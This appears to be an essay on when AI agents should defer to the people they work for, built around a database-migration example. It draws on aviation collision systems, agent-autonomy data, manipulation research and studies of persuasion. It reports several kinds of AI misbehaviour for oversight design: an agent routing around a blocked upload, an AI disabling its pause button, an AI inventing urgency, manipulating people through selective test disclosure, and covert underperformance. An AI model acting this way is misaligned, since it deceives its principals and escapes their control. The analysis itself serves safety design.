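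In one of these, a person wants a robot to do either A or B, but each time she speaks she gives the wrong answer with probability ε. Before she says anything, the robot commits itself to acting once she has given an order and confirmed it k − 1 times. If she fails to confirm, they start again. Each step of delay multiplies the value of success by γ, so her discounted chance of getting what she wants is

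γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ)).

With ε at 10% and γ at 0.99, this comes to 0.891 if the robot obeys the first order, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. So it asks once and then has to obey. When time is shorter, with γ at 0.9, obeying at once gives 0.81 and asking gives 0.77, so the robot doesn't ask. At this error rate, asking for confirmation is worthwhile only if each step of delay reduces the value by less than about 6%.

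Asking again catches slips of the tongue, but it wouldn't catch the manager's 5%, because she would sincerely give the same order twice. To correct a mistaken belief, the AI has to include the date fields in its question.

Heitzig and Potham also prove that the AI does at least as well if it commits in advance to a fixed way of behaving. A rational person who isn't sure what an AI will do can plan better once it has ruled some things out. If the migration agent promises never to make the switch without an answer when the risk is above 25%, the manager can go to bed. The proof assumes that she is perfectly rational and that the promise is binding, but a promise made in a chat window doesn't bind the agent.

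One drawback of the proposal is that, in most versions of the model, the AI lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would end its help permanently. If people depend on it heavily enough, it may disable the pause button as well. A designer who wants the manager to be able to stop the AI would have to guarantee that separately.

### Two answers at 36,000 feet

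Aviation has tested some of these arrangements in emergencies that left only seconds to act. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing were on crossing paths at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision is close, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The BFU, Germany's air accident bureau, reconstructed what followed in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

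A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. As he finished speaking, TCAS commanded them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Russian copilot pointed out the command to climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, and all 71 people on board died.

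The controller had authority over both aircraft but had less information than was available from their TCAS units. TCAS didn't transmit its commands to the ground, and the Boeing's crew found the radio busy, so they reported their descent only 13 seconds before the collision. The controller also told the Russian crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. Consulting him would have used up the time without improving the decision. The BFU concluded that the only sensible procedure is for the crew to follow a TCAS command without delay and then report it.

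The Russian crew had half a minute to decide whether to follow TCAS or the controller, and the documents meant to guide pilots disagreed. The US aviation authority and Eurocontrol had published clear instructions for responding to a TCAS command, but these didn't bind the Russian crew. The international rules were less consistent. One document warned pilots against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS command, while another let them use their best judgement. The Russian jet's manual counted the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision and called TCAS an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots not to delay their response to it.

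The Boeing's crew followed TCAS correctly, and this took them into the other aircraft's path. If they had ignored it and stayed level, the Russian jet would have passed about 1,100 feet below them. TCAS can reverse its commands when a crew does the opposite of what it advised, but only once the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two were descending together and never met that condition. An automatic system can make matters worse if only some of the people involved follow it. If the migration agent has authority to pause, the engineer on duty has to know, or he may restart the job by hand.

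TCAS only recommends a manoeuvre, which puts it at level 4. But pilots must obey it at once, so it works more like level 7, with the pilot carrying out the machine's decision. Pilots may, however, depart from the controller's instructions only as far as the TCAS command requires, and must return to them when the danger is over. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports Eurocontrol's view that TCAS commands take priority over nearly everything except the need to avoid hitting the ground.

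### Taking the controls from an unconscious pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes can't follow advice. A tight turn can make a pilot faint or lose track of which way is up, and a sound aircraft can then fly into the ground. The US Air Force tried warnings first, but *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that these were insufficient because they produced false alarms, pilots could misread them, and an unconscious pilot couldn't respond.

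The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control instead of asking the pilot. Niedober et al. (2014) describe how it locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map and projects the aircraft's path. If a crash is imminent, it levels the wings, pulls up hard and hands the controls back. The head-up display video in Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016) shows one such recovery. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 13.

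The designers ranked three principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions, even though avoiding collisions was the system's purpose. To help decide when the system could step in, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. This gave the designers a "nuisance budget", the interval between when an automatic recovery would no longer annoy a pilot and the last moment it would still clear the ground. The system acts only inside that interval, after an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

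Auto-GCAS rarely has to overrule anyone, because no pilot wants to hit the ground, and by the time the system acts, she has either missed the danger or can't respond. She also gives up very little control, since the system returns it within moments and she can switch the system off before or during a flight. Few conflicts between an AI and its principal are this simple. The manager, unlike a pilot who has passed out, is conscious and may know about a repair, and nobody has measured how long the AI can wait before pausing.

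Full authority also changes how people behave. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect Auto-GCAS to save them may fly more aggressively. The 15 test pilots they interviewed liked the display's two arrows, which move toward each other as a recovery approaches, but those arrows could also help a pilot fly nearer to the limit. A manager who knows the AI will block any dangerous migration might likewise stop checking scripts.

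### AI agents on long tasks

AI agents seldom have only 36 seconds, but people often walk away while the agents work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. Half of the agent's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

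On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice of approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval for an action in 11%. The five common reasons Anthropic listed for stopping did not include disagreement over a fact, though some of the choices may have involved one. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

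As people gained experience, they approved fewer steps and interrupted more. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking every action to watching and stepping in. If so, the agent works something like Freedman and Gleave's nearly corrigible robot. But this kind of supervision fails when the manager has gone to bed, because someone has to be watching to interrupt.

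Other users have stopped reviewing what they approve. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, and in 80 of them the user had approved everything automatically. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Such logs don't show how many of the remaining approvals people read. The behavior of the testers who let through most of the dangerous commands suggests that it isn't many.

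Asking about everything may be less safe than asking selectively. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a fixed number of requests and then gets steadily worse. With that number set at 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system referred every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it referred 64% of all actions. This result follows from the assumption about fatigue, which Turan didn't measure in people. An attacker could exploit such fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones.

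The obvious way to choose is to ask before actions that nobody can undo. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* already distinguish between deleting a file they can restore and permanently changing a system. Irreversible actions also seem to be rare. Among nearly a million actions that Anthropic sampled from its business customers' agents, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 500 actions overnight would stop about four times. However, Claude classified the actions, and even a small error rate could hide many of the irreversible ones.

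Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a classifier reviews each action, works roughly at level 7. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in automatic mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

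When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to get the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* discusses what a denial means in that case. At Anthropic, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public site instead, and the classifier had to stop it. If the manager forbids the migration script, an agent could convert the dates some other way and migrate anyway. Her refusal should cover the result she wants to prevent as well as the command she was shown.

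### Who decides what is urgent

An AI that may act without asking in an emergency has a reason to treat situations as emergencies. If each hour of delay causes a loss of c, the AI should wait h hours only if ch < 6q. When q is 80%, an AI that sets c at 10 instead of 1 can stop waiting after 29 minutes instead of 4.8 hours. An AI that wants the job finished may overestimate c without lying. The manager should therefore set c herself, before anything goes wrong.

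The same goes for the definition of an emergency. TCAS and Auto-GCAS act on distances, heights and times that engineers and pilots fixed in advance, so a judgment that the flight plan is bad cannot trigger either system. For the migration, the manager could define an emergency as damage that a pause would prevent and that would otherwise occur before anyone on her contact list can answer. She could also limit the AI's emergency powers to a pause of at most four hours. A false alarm would then mean a loss of 4, while a false emergency that let the AI start a migration could mean a loss of 30.

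The AI can also create urgency by speaking up late. If it finds the date fields at three in the afternoon and mentions them at five to midnight, there is no time to ask only because it waited nearly nine hours. Other AIs can add to the pressure, as in the game studied by Agrawal and colleagues, so a pause should apply to every system involved.

To check such claims afterwards, a reviewer needs a record that the AI can't edit. Before it acts, the AI should log what it found and when, how long it thought it had, whom it tried to reach and what it is about to do. A second copy is worth keeping in case the first is lost. The Überlingen crash destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but investigators recovered some of its data from the other aircraft's computer.

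The reviewer can then ask whether the damage would have happened when the AI said it would, whether anyone could have answered in time, and whether a milder step would have worked. For a paused migration, running the script on a copy helps answer the first question. The reviewer should also check nights when the AI raised no alarm, because reviewing only the emergencies it declared won't show whether it missed others.

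A short clean record doesn't justify wider powers. An AI whose claims of urgency are false one time in ten still has about a 4% chance of making thirty true claims in a row. If the reviewer finds unjustified claims, the AI can lose its emergency powers until someone restores them, much as Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. That would deter an AI that values its future freedom to act, but not one that needs to act alone only once, so the manager should exclude the final switch to the new database from the AI's emergency powers.

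## Keeping disclosure from becoming manipulation

An AI with no power to stop the migration can still stop it by influencing the manager. She gives the order and the AI obeys it whether the AI lays out what it knows about the date fields and lets her judge, or chooses and arranges the same facts so that she could hardly say anything but "postpone".

*Rational persuasion* means changing someone's mind by openly offering reasons and evidence they can examine. *Manipulation* means changing it by bypassing or weakening their ability to reason about the matter. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definitions in testing a Google DeepMind model. The definitions are clear at the extremes, but many messages a migration agent might send fall in between.

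### Three accounts of manipulation

One account holds that manipulation bypasses reason. The standard example is a subliminal message that makes people want a drink without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that this definition is too narrow, because someone being guilt-tripped is still thinking, only less well. If we widen the definition to include every influence that isn't strictly rational, it also covers graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

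*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and that person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. Persuasion and coercion are open, since people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them. But nagging and peer pressure are open too, and most people would call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are mostly failed attempts at hidden influence, since a person who notices what someone is doing to her can allow for it.

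On a third account, manipulation is tricking someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or attention fixed on something less important. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account, then argues that it fails. Its supporters disagree about whether the state must actually be faulty or whether the manipulator only has to believe it is. This distinction matters when an AI discloses a contrary belief. If the AI sincerely reports a 40% risk and the true risk is 5%, it has given the manager a false belief, but it would be odd to say it manipulated her.

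### Three hard cases

Suppose that everything the AI tells the manager is true, and consider three things it might do:

- It mentions that a rival company lost its customer records in a migration and closed within a year.
- It knows that she took the blame for a batch of wrong invoices last year, so it opens its warning with what could happen to the invoices.
- She reads the warning and says go, and it repeats the warning every twenty minutes until midnight.

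| | Bypasses reason | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening fact | Only if every appeal to fear counts | No, if she can see that the AI wants to worry her | Yes, if she ends up more afraid than the facts warrant |
| Tailored emphasis | Not in the strict sense | Yes, unless she knows why invoices came first | Yes, if invoices matter less than the emphasis suggests |
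| Persistence | Not in the strict sense | No | Not obviously |

The migration's payoffs help with the first case, though no column settles all three. The manager and the AI disagree only about the probability of corruption, and the story about the rival company is no evidence about tonight's script. If the story sways her, it does so by making the loss feel larger. If she starts to treat corruption as a loss of 300 instead of 30, her break-even probability falls from 25% to 10/310, or about 3%. She then postpones even though her own estimate is still 5% and she has learned nothing about the disputed fact. A designer can therefore check whether each sentence in a warning bears on the probability. If the AI thinks she has underestimated the damage, it should raise that separately and give its reasons.

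The AI must put some fact first, but that doesn't justify tailoring the choice to play on a manager's old embarrassment. It can put first whatever contributed most to its estimate, and do so for every manager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point in answering a defence of "nudges", small changes in how a choice looks that steer people towards one option. On a crowded train, Jones can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes.

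The AI should also state the risk both ways, as a 40% chance of corruption and a 60% chance of success. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate", though the two rates mean the same thing.

A ban on tailoring would probably make an AI only slightly less persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people discuss political issues with AI models, some of which received personal information about the participants. Personalization never increased opinion change by more than one percentage point.

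Persistence is easiest to condemn on a fourth account, which treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Even on this account, it matters whether the persistence brings new arguments. Someone who keeps offering fresh arguments to a person who doesn't want them is overdoing it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that this is manipulation. The sixth copy of the same warning, however, gives the manager no new reason and only makes refusal more tiring.

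The philosopher Alan Strudler described manipulation as producing an effect that depends on the person not knowing how it is produced. This suggests testing a warning by imagining that the AI also explains why it chose each fact. The warning would be no less effective if the AI added "I put the date fields first because they account for most of my estimate", but adding "I mentioned the bankrupt company because frightened managers postpone" would ruin it. Nagging passes this test because the person being nagged knows exactly how it works, so the designer needs a separate limit on repetition.

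Many philosophers think that manipulation is usually wrong but that other considerations can outweigh this, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. If the AI defended frightening the manager on the grounds that it saves her 6, it would be assuming a 40% risk, which is what they disagree about. Permission to manipulate people when the stakes are high would also give the AI a reason to conclude that they are high, as happens with emergency powers.

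### A test that is only just convincing

An AI can steer a person's decision without frightening her, flattering her or lying to her. Suppose its developers penalized it for corrupted data but never for delays, and it is now biased toward halting every data migration. It has to tell her the truth, but it can choose which test to run on the migration script, so it could pick the one most likely to persuade her to halt.

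The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced a model of this situation in 2011 and called it *Bayesian persuasion*. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) explains that the sender in this model commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. The receiver, who knows the rule, sees the result, updates her beliefs correctly and acts.

The AI commits to a test that raises an alarm at every real fault and at 3/19 of sound migrations, or about 16%, and it explains all of this to the manager. She expects 5 of every 100 migrations to be faulty. All 5 set off the alarm, and so do 15 of the 95 sound ones. When she hears an alarm, the chance of a fault is therefore 5 in 20, or 25%, which is exactly her break-even probability. Going ahead and halting are then equally good, and we can assume that she halts in that case.

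| | Share she halts | Sound migrations halted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| The AI's test | 20% | 15% | 8 |
| Full information | 5% | 0% | 9.5 |

With the AI's test, she goes ahead with 80% of migrations, always safely, and averages 0.8 × 10 = 8 per migration. She would average the same by ignoring the AI and running every migration. The AI's ability to detect every fault could be worth another 1.5 per migration to her, but she gains nothing from it. The AI gets four times as many halts as there are faults.

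The AI can't get her to halt more often than this. However it designs the test, her beliefs after the results must average out to the 5% she started with. Here, her belief is 25% a fifth of the time and 0% otherwise, and 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 0% = 5%. She halts only at 25% or above, so she can halt at most 5/25, or a fifth, of the time. If the test raised more false alarms, each alarm would be weaker evidence, and she would rightly ignore it.

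The manager would have trouble finding fault with the AI, because it hid nothing about the test and reported every result. Its record would also look excellent, since it says "25%" after each alarm and 25% of those migrations would have failed. But an AI can be truthful and have an accurate record while giving her worthless advice. An honest adviser would have chosen a test with fewer false alarms, or run a second test after the first alarm.

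### Showing her one result out of ten

The manager at least broke even in that example, because she knew how the AI chose what to show her. If she doesn't know this, true statements can leave her far worse off.

Suppose the AI runs ten tests of the same kind, whose false alarms are independent. If any test raises an alarm, the AI shows her that result and doesn't mention the other tests. She assumes it ran only one test, puts the risk at 25% and halts. A sound migration passes all ten tests only (16/19)¹⁰ of the time, or about 18%, so she halts 83% of all migrations, and her expected value falls from 8 to about 1.7.

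If the AI had shown her all ten results, she would have done almost perfectly, with an expected value of about 9.5. The test never misses a real fault, so a single clean result proves that the script is sound, and a sound script almost always produces at least one. Selective disclosure lowers her expected value by nearly 8 per migration here.

A suspicious manager could work out what was missing. If she knew that the AI had run ten tests and wanted a halt, she would expect it to show her every alarm, and would conclude that the nine tests it left out were clean. Economists call this *unravelling*, because withholding a result reveals it. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) points out that this depends on evidence being readily available and easy to check. Otherwise silence is ambiguous. For example, a manager who doesn't know how many tests the AI ran can infer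 nothing from the ones it leaves out.

Mahmud and colleagues studied this problem with a game in which one language model describes a job candidate, an insurance claim or a used car, and another decides which statements to accept. The second model can check some of the statements, for a penalty, and the first loses points if a reliable check contradicts it. In tournaments between five models, good persuaders were often poor at resisting persuasion. The persuaders switched between inventing, exaggerating and omitting facts as the researchers varied what could be checked. In one illustration, a model submitting an insurance claim reports a lab test but leaves out the patient's risk factors. The screening model detects the omission but misinterprets it and judges the claim too favourably.

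A designer who penalizes only false statements should therefore expect more omissions, but the rule against lying is still worth having. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which people and language models tried to persuade someone of an answer. The models made false statements in 51% of their conversations and technically true but misleading ones in 37%. Persuaders, whether human or model, misled without also lying in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. They seem to have found lying easier. The judges who labelled the conversations agreed least about which statements were misleading, so misleading with true statements is also the hardest kind of steering to police.

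### How much a misaligned adviser can help

The manager gained nothing from an AI that wanted every migration halted. Yachbes and Tardos asked how general this is. In their model, the human guesses the answers to n yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each one she gets right. The AI knows all the answers but wants her to say "yes" as often as possible. Write R₀ for the score she would expect on her own. If the AI reveals information in whatever way suits it best, she can expect at most

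(n + R₀)/2.

This is halfway between her score without the AI and a perfect score, so the AI closes at most half of that gap. She can always expect at least n/2 by guessing, so the AI can raise her score by at most 50%.

She gains nothing if the answers are unrelated, because the AI can then treat each question separately and make every "yes" only just convincing, as it did with the alarm. When the answers are related, what the AI reveals about one question may also tell her something about another, so it can't always keep all her beliefs at the tipping point. Yachbes and Tardos found a case with six questions in which she gains about 26% (a ratio of 39/31), so the highest possible gain is between 26% and 50%.

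These are upper limits that assume a human who knows the AI's rule and reasons perfectly. Such a person never does worse than she would alone, because she can always ignore the AI, but real people can do much worse.

### Steering physicians

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had 225 physicians from 42 countries work through anonymized cases in neurocritical care, a field they all knew well. Each physician made a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment with help from an AI. The model was always the same, but it had secret instructions to steer the physician towards the correct option in some cases and towards a harmful one in others. Experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

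| At 2,485 targeted decisions | AI steering towards correct options | AI steering towards harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the hostile AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Two physicians said they suspected systematic steering.

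Every physician had the final say, but they had no reason to think that the AI's aims had changed, so they couldn't discount its advice the way the manager discounts an alarm. The trial compared two versions of an AI, so we can't tell how many harmful decisions the physicians would have made alone. But some of the harm clearly came from the AI, because 49% is far above any rate of harmful decisions they made with the helpful version. Few of them noticed, which is worrying for a designer because an evaluation that relies on users to report manipulation would have missed nearly all of it.

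### Manipulative phrases and what they predict

Akbulut and colleagues looked for obvious traces of steering in an AI's language in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. People gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, then either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of information cards. Afterwards, they gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

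Both versions of the AI had a hidden goal. One was instructed to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency, while the other was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent false information. In the policy studies, another language model checked the conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of the first version's responses and 8.8% of the second's.

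The large difference in tactics didn't produce an equally large difference in results. On public policy, both versions influenced people more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. The openly manipulative version did better on some measures in finance and health. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned others or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade.

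A filter that counted manipulative phrases would therefore be a poor measure of how much an AI influences people. It would still catch something worth preventing, since Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as a harm even when it fails. But their list of eight tactics doesn't include selective disclosure, so a response could avoid all eight and still leave out important information. Both versions of the AI argued for one side, and the cards favoured one side too.

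### Many facts, and less accurate ones

In the 2025 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling the AI to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and moral appeals. Conversations with those instructions moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was simply told to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points.

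This is less encouraging for rational persuasion than it sounds, because the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims. When GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions, perhaps because an AI that needs twenty-five supporting facts can run out of accurate ones.

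People seem largely unable to tell when an AI's claims are inaccurate. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI models changed people's political opinions more than champion debaters did, even after the debaters had trained against the AI. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation. Their accuracy had almost no bearing on whether listeners thought their partner had "lied or made things up", and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

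When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it made only about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters. Most of the AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation to 1.9 five to ten months later, but that does little to help a manager who has to decide tonight.

Facts can also correct people who are wrong. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied AI conversations with people who believed conspiracy theories. When the AI could offer facts and counterarguments but wasn't told to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when it was trying to persuade. When it had to persuade without evidence, belief fell by only 3.8 points. So removing the word "persuade" from a migration agent's instructions probably won't make it less influential. Even a plain list of facts will influence the manager, which is fine if the facts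 are correct and fairly chosen.

A migration warning is easier to check than a political argument. The manager can open the script and check a claim about date fields in a minute or two. But she can't do that for 37 claims before midnight, so a long warning may persuade her largely by its length.

### Why an obedient AI would shape its orders

The AIs in these experiments steered people because someone had instructed them to. An AI might also start steering because it is obedient.

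An AI that wants exactly what the manager wants and will never disobey her can still have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose it believes the risk is 40%. If an honest warning makes her postpone 70% of the time, the AI expects 0.3 × −6 = −1.8. If an exaggerated warning would make her postpone 95% of the time, it expects 0.05 × −6 = −0.3, so by its own estimate it gains 1.5 by exaggerating. An AI with permission to cancel the migration could get 0 without her agreement. Without that permission, an obedient AI can only affect the outcome by changing her opinion.

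This can happen without hostility if the AI cares about the outcome and expects her to go ahead after an honest warning. The AI is also well equipped to steer her, because following her instructions properly requires understanding how she thinks. Recommendation systems already do something similar on a small scale when they serve people what they choose and gradually change those choices.

Steering can affect more than a single order. The AI might persuade the manager to lower the threshold in her advance instructions from 25% to 10%. It could then cancel many more migrations while following her instructions exactly, and the logs would show that the manager decided and the AI complied.

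One proposed remedy is conditional obedience, in which the AI follows an order only if its designers would have approved of it with full information. An AI that can refuse has less need to manipulate. But it also acts unilaterally, on its own belief, whenever it thinks the manager is wrong. If a colleague has repaired the script without the AI knowing, the manager's order no longer corrects the AI's mistake.

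A human is vigilant if she halts the AI whenever continuing looks worse on her information. Requiring vigilance rules out an AI that hides a fault to keep her from stopping it. It doesn't rule out manipulating her into stopping the AI unnecessarily, since a manager who halts sound migrations because of a cleverly chosen test is still vigilant.

A more promising approach is to give the AI no stake in her answer. Its developers could reward it for accurate forecasts and for carrying out whatever she decides, without making the reward depend on which option she chooses. They could also have one AI estimate the risk and another run the migration. An AI might still come to care about the outcome in ways its developers didn't intend, so they need safeguards that work even if it does.

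### Evidence for both sides

In the example with ten tests, the manager went from about 1.7 to about 9.5 when she saw every result. The uneditable log of the AI's emergency actions should therefore also list each test before it runs and record the result. The manager can then see when the AI has left out a result and count the omission against it.

Complete results and a short message about them serve the manager better than a summary of "arguments on both sides", because the AI writes both sides and can make a strong case for postponing and a weak one for going ahead. Even sincere arguments for both answers gave people no overall advantage in Recchia and colleagues' experiments.

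The designer should limit the length of that message, since the AI's advantage over human debaters disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. But a length limit forces the AI to choose what to include, which was the original problem. If the message links to the full log, she or a colleague can check what the AI chose.

### Declaring what the AI wants

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this disclosure protects people from persuasion, in an experiment where 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy.

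| What people saw | Average change in opinion, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying it as AI | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew. When people learned the chatbot's goal and that it had instructions to hide it, the chatbot's influence fell by roughly half. By Strudler's standard, about half of the effect depended on people not knowing this.

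For the migration, the AI might usefully say, "My training penalized me for corrupted data but not for delays, so I may be too quick to recommend postponing." The manager could then check more carefully any warning that only just reaches 25%.

But the experiment measured how far people moved, not whether they ended up closer to the truth. A declaration that makes the manager discount everything also makes her discount good warnings. Suppose it halves the share of warnings she heeds, from 70% to 35% for correct ones and from 30% to 15% for mistaken ones. If the AI is right in half of its disagreements, the warning's gain over silent obedience falls from 0.9 to 0.45. If the AI is instead steering her and gets her to postpone 80% of the time whether or not it is right, the same halving reduces her loss from 0.8 to 0.4. Declared goals are most useful when she can use them to work out which kind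 of AI she has. A standard notice on every warning wouldn't help her do that, and people may stop reading it.

A declaration's reliability also depends on whoever writes it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such declarations should be binding and open to audit. Even then, developers can't declare a goal that they don't know their AI has.

### A second adviser with different biases

If one AI wants to halt migrations, another that wants them to go ahead has a strong incentive to bring up the clean results. Debate relies on the same rivalry, but the manager can benefit even if the advisers don't argue with each other.

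Yachbes and Tardos describe a model by Collina and colleagues in which a human consults several AIs, each misaligned in a different way. Competition among the AIs can leave her about as well off as a perfectly aligned AI would, if her values are close to some weighted average of theirs. For example, suppose she counts corruption as a loss of 30, one AI counts it as 90 and another as 10, and all three agree about everything else. Her figure is a quarter of the first AI's plus three quarters of the second's, so the condition holds. If the AIs counted it as 90 and 50, no weighted average would be as low as 30, and the result would not apply to her.

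Two copies of one model, or two models whose developers both penalized corruption and ignored delays, are likely to fail this condition. They may agree, and the manager might mistake their agreement for confirmation. The second adviser should come from a different developer if possible, and should see the raw test results rather than the first AI's account of them. Choosing advisers whose biases fall on opposite sides of her values is harder, because the designer has to know roughly what those biases are.

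### Not training for agreement

A developer could unintentionally teach an AI to steer people. Suppose a company keeps the versions of its migration agent whose warnings managers accept most often. It is then selecting for whatever makes managers accept a warning.

Hackenburg and colleagues did this deliberately in their 2025 experiments. They trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, had the chatbot write at least twelve replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 percentage points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger system. The procedure needs no manipulative instructions, so a reviewer reading the agent's prompt would find nothing wrong.

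Acceptance rates are still worth recording, as long as nobody trains the AI on them. The developer can reward accurate forecasts instead, but accuracy alone is not enough, because the test with the 16% false-alarm rate produced perfectly accurate forecasts. The reward should also favour tests that separate sound scripts from faulty ones.

Running postponed migrations on a copy also helps to reveal this kind of steering. If a share φ of them fail, each postponement has gained her 40φ − 10 on average, which is 14 at 60% and zero at 25%. Warnings that cluster just above her break-even probability are another bad sign, particularly if they move when she changes her payoffs. An AI that reports what it has found has no reason to change its risk estimate when her payoffs change.

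## What deferring requires after the human has decided

The manager has read the AI's warning about the date fields and seen its estimate of 40% next to her own 5%. At ten to midnight she replies, "Go ahead." The AI still expects her to lose 6, and it has five ways to respond.

| Response | What the manager knows | Who decides whether the migration runs | Is it deferring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | The AI's view and what it is doing | She does | Yes |
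| Compliance with a recorded objection | The same, and that a record exists | She does | Yes, unless the record serves as a threat |
| Open refusal to take part | That the AI won't do the job | She does, if someone else can run it | Only partly |
| Appeal to someone above her | That the AI has gone to her boss | Her boss | Yes, if the company allows such appeals |
| Covert underperformance | Nothing about what the AI is really doing | The AI | No |

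Under full compliance, the AI does its best to make her decision turn out well. While the script runs, the AI checks the doubtful dates and reports the first one the script misreads, because she will want to know early if she was wrong.

When the AI records an objection, it logs its warning, the human's answer and the eventual result. She needs these entries to judge how far to trust the next warning, but the record can also put pressure on her. The manager who feared blame for ignoring a warning had a personal break-even probability of 10% instead of 25%, and the AI would exploit that fear with a message like "Please confirm that you accept responsibility". It can avoid this by logging every disagreement in the same format, with her reasons beside its own.

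An open refusal leaves the decision with her only if someone else can run the script. If an engineer can do it by hand in an extra hour, she loses 1 and still gets her migration. If nobody else can, the refusal cancels the job, which a disagreement about the odds doesn't justify. A refusal also has to come before the work starts. In the earlier example where the AI had already deleted the old database, stopping halfway meant a loss of 50. Askell and Carlsmith compare this to a surgeon with doubts, who should decline the operation rather than stop in the middle.

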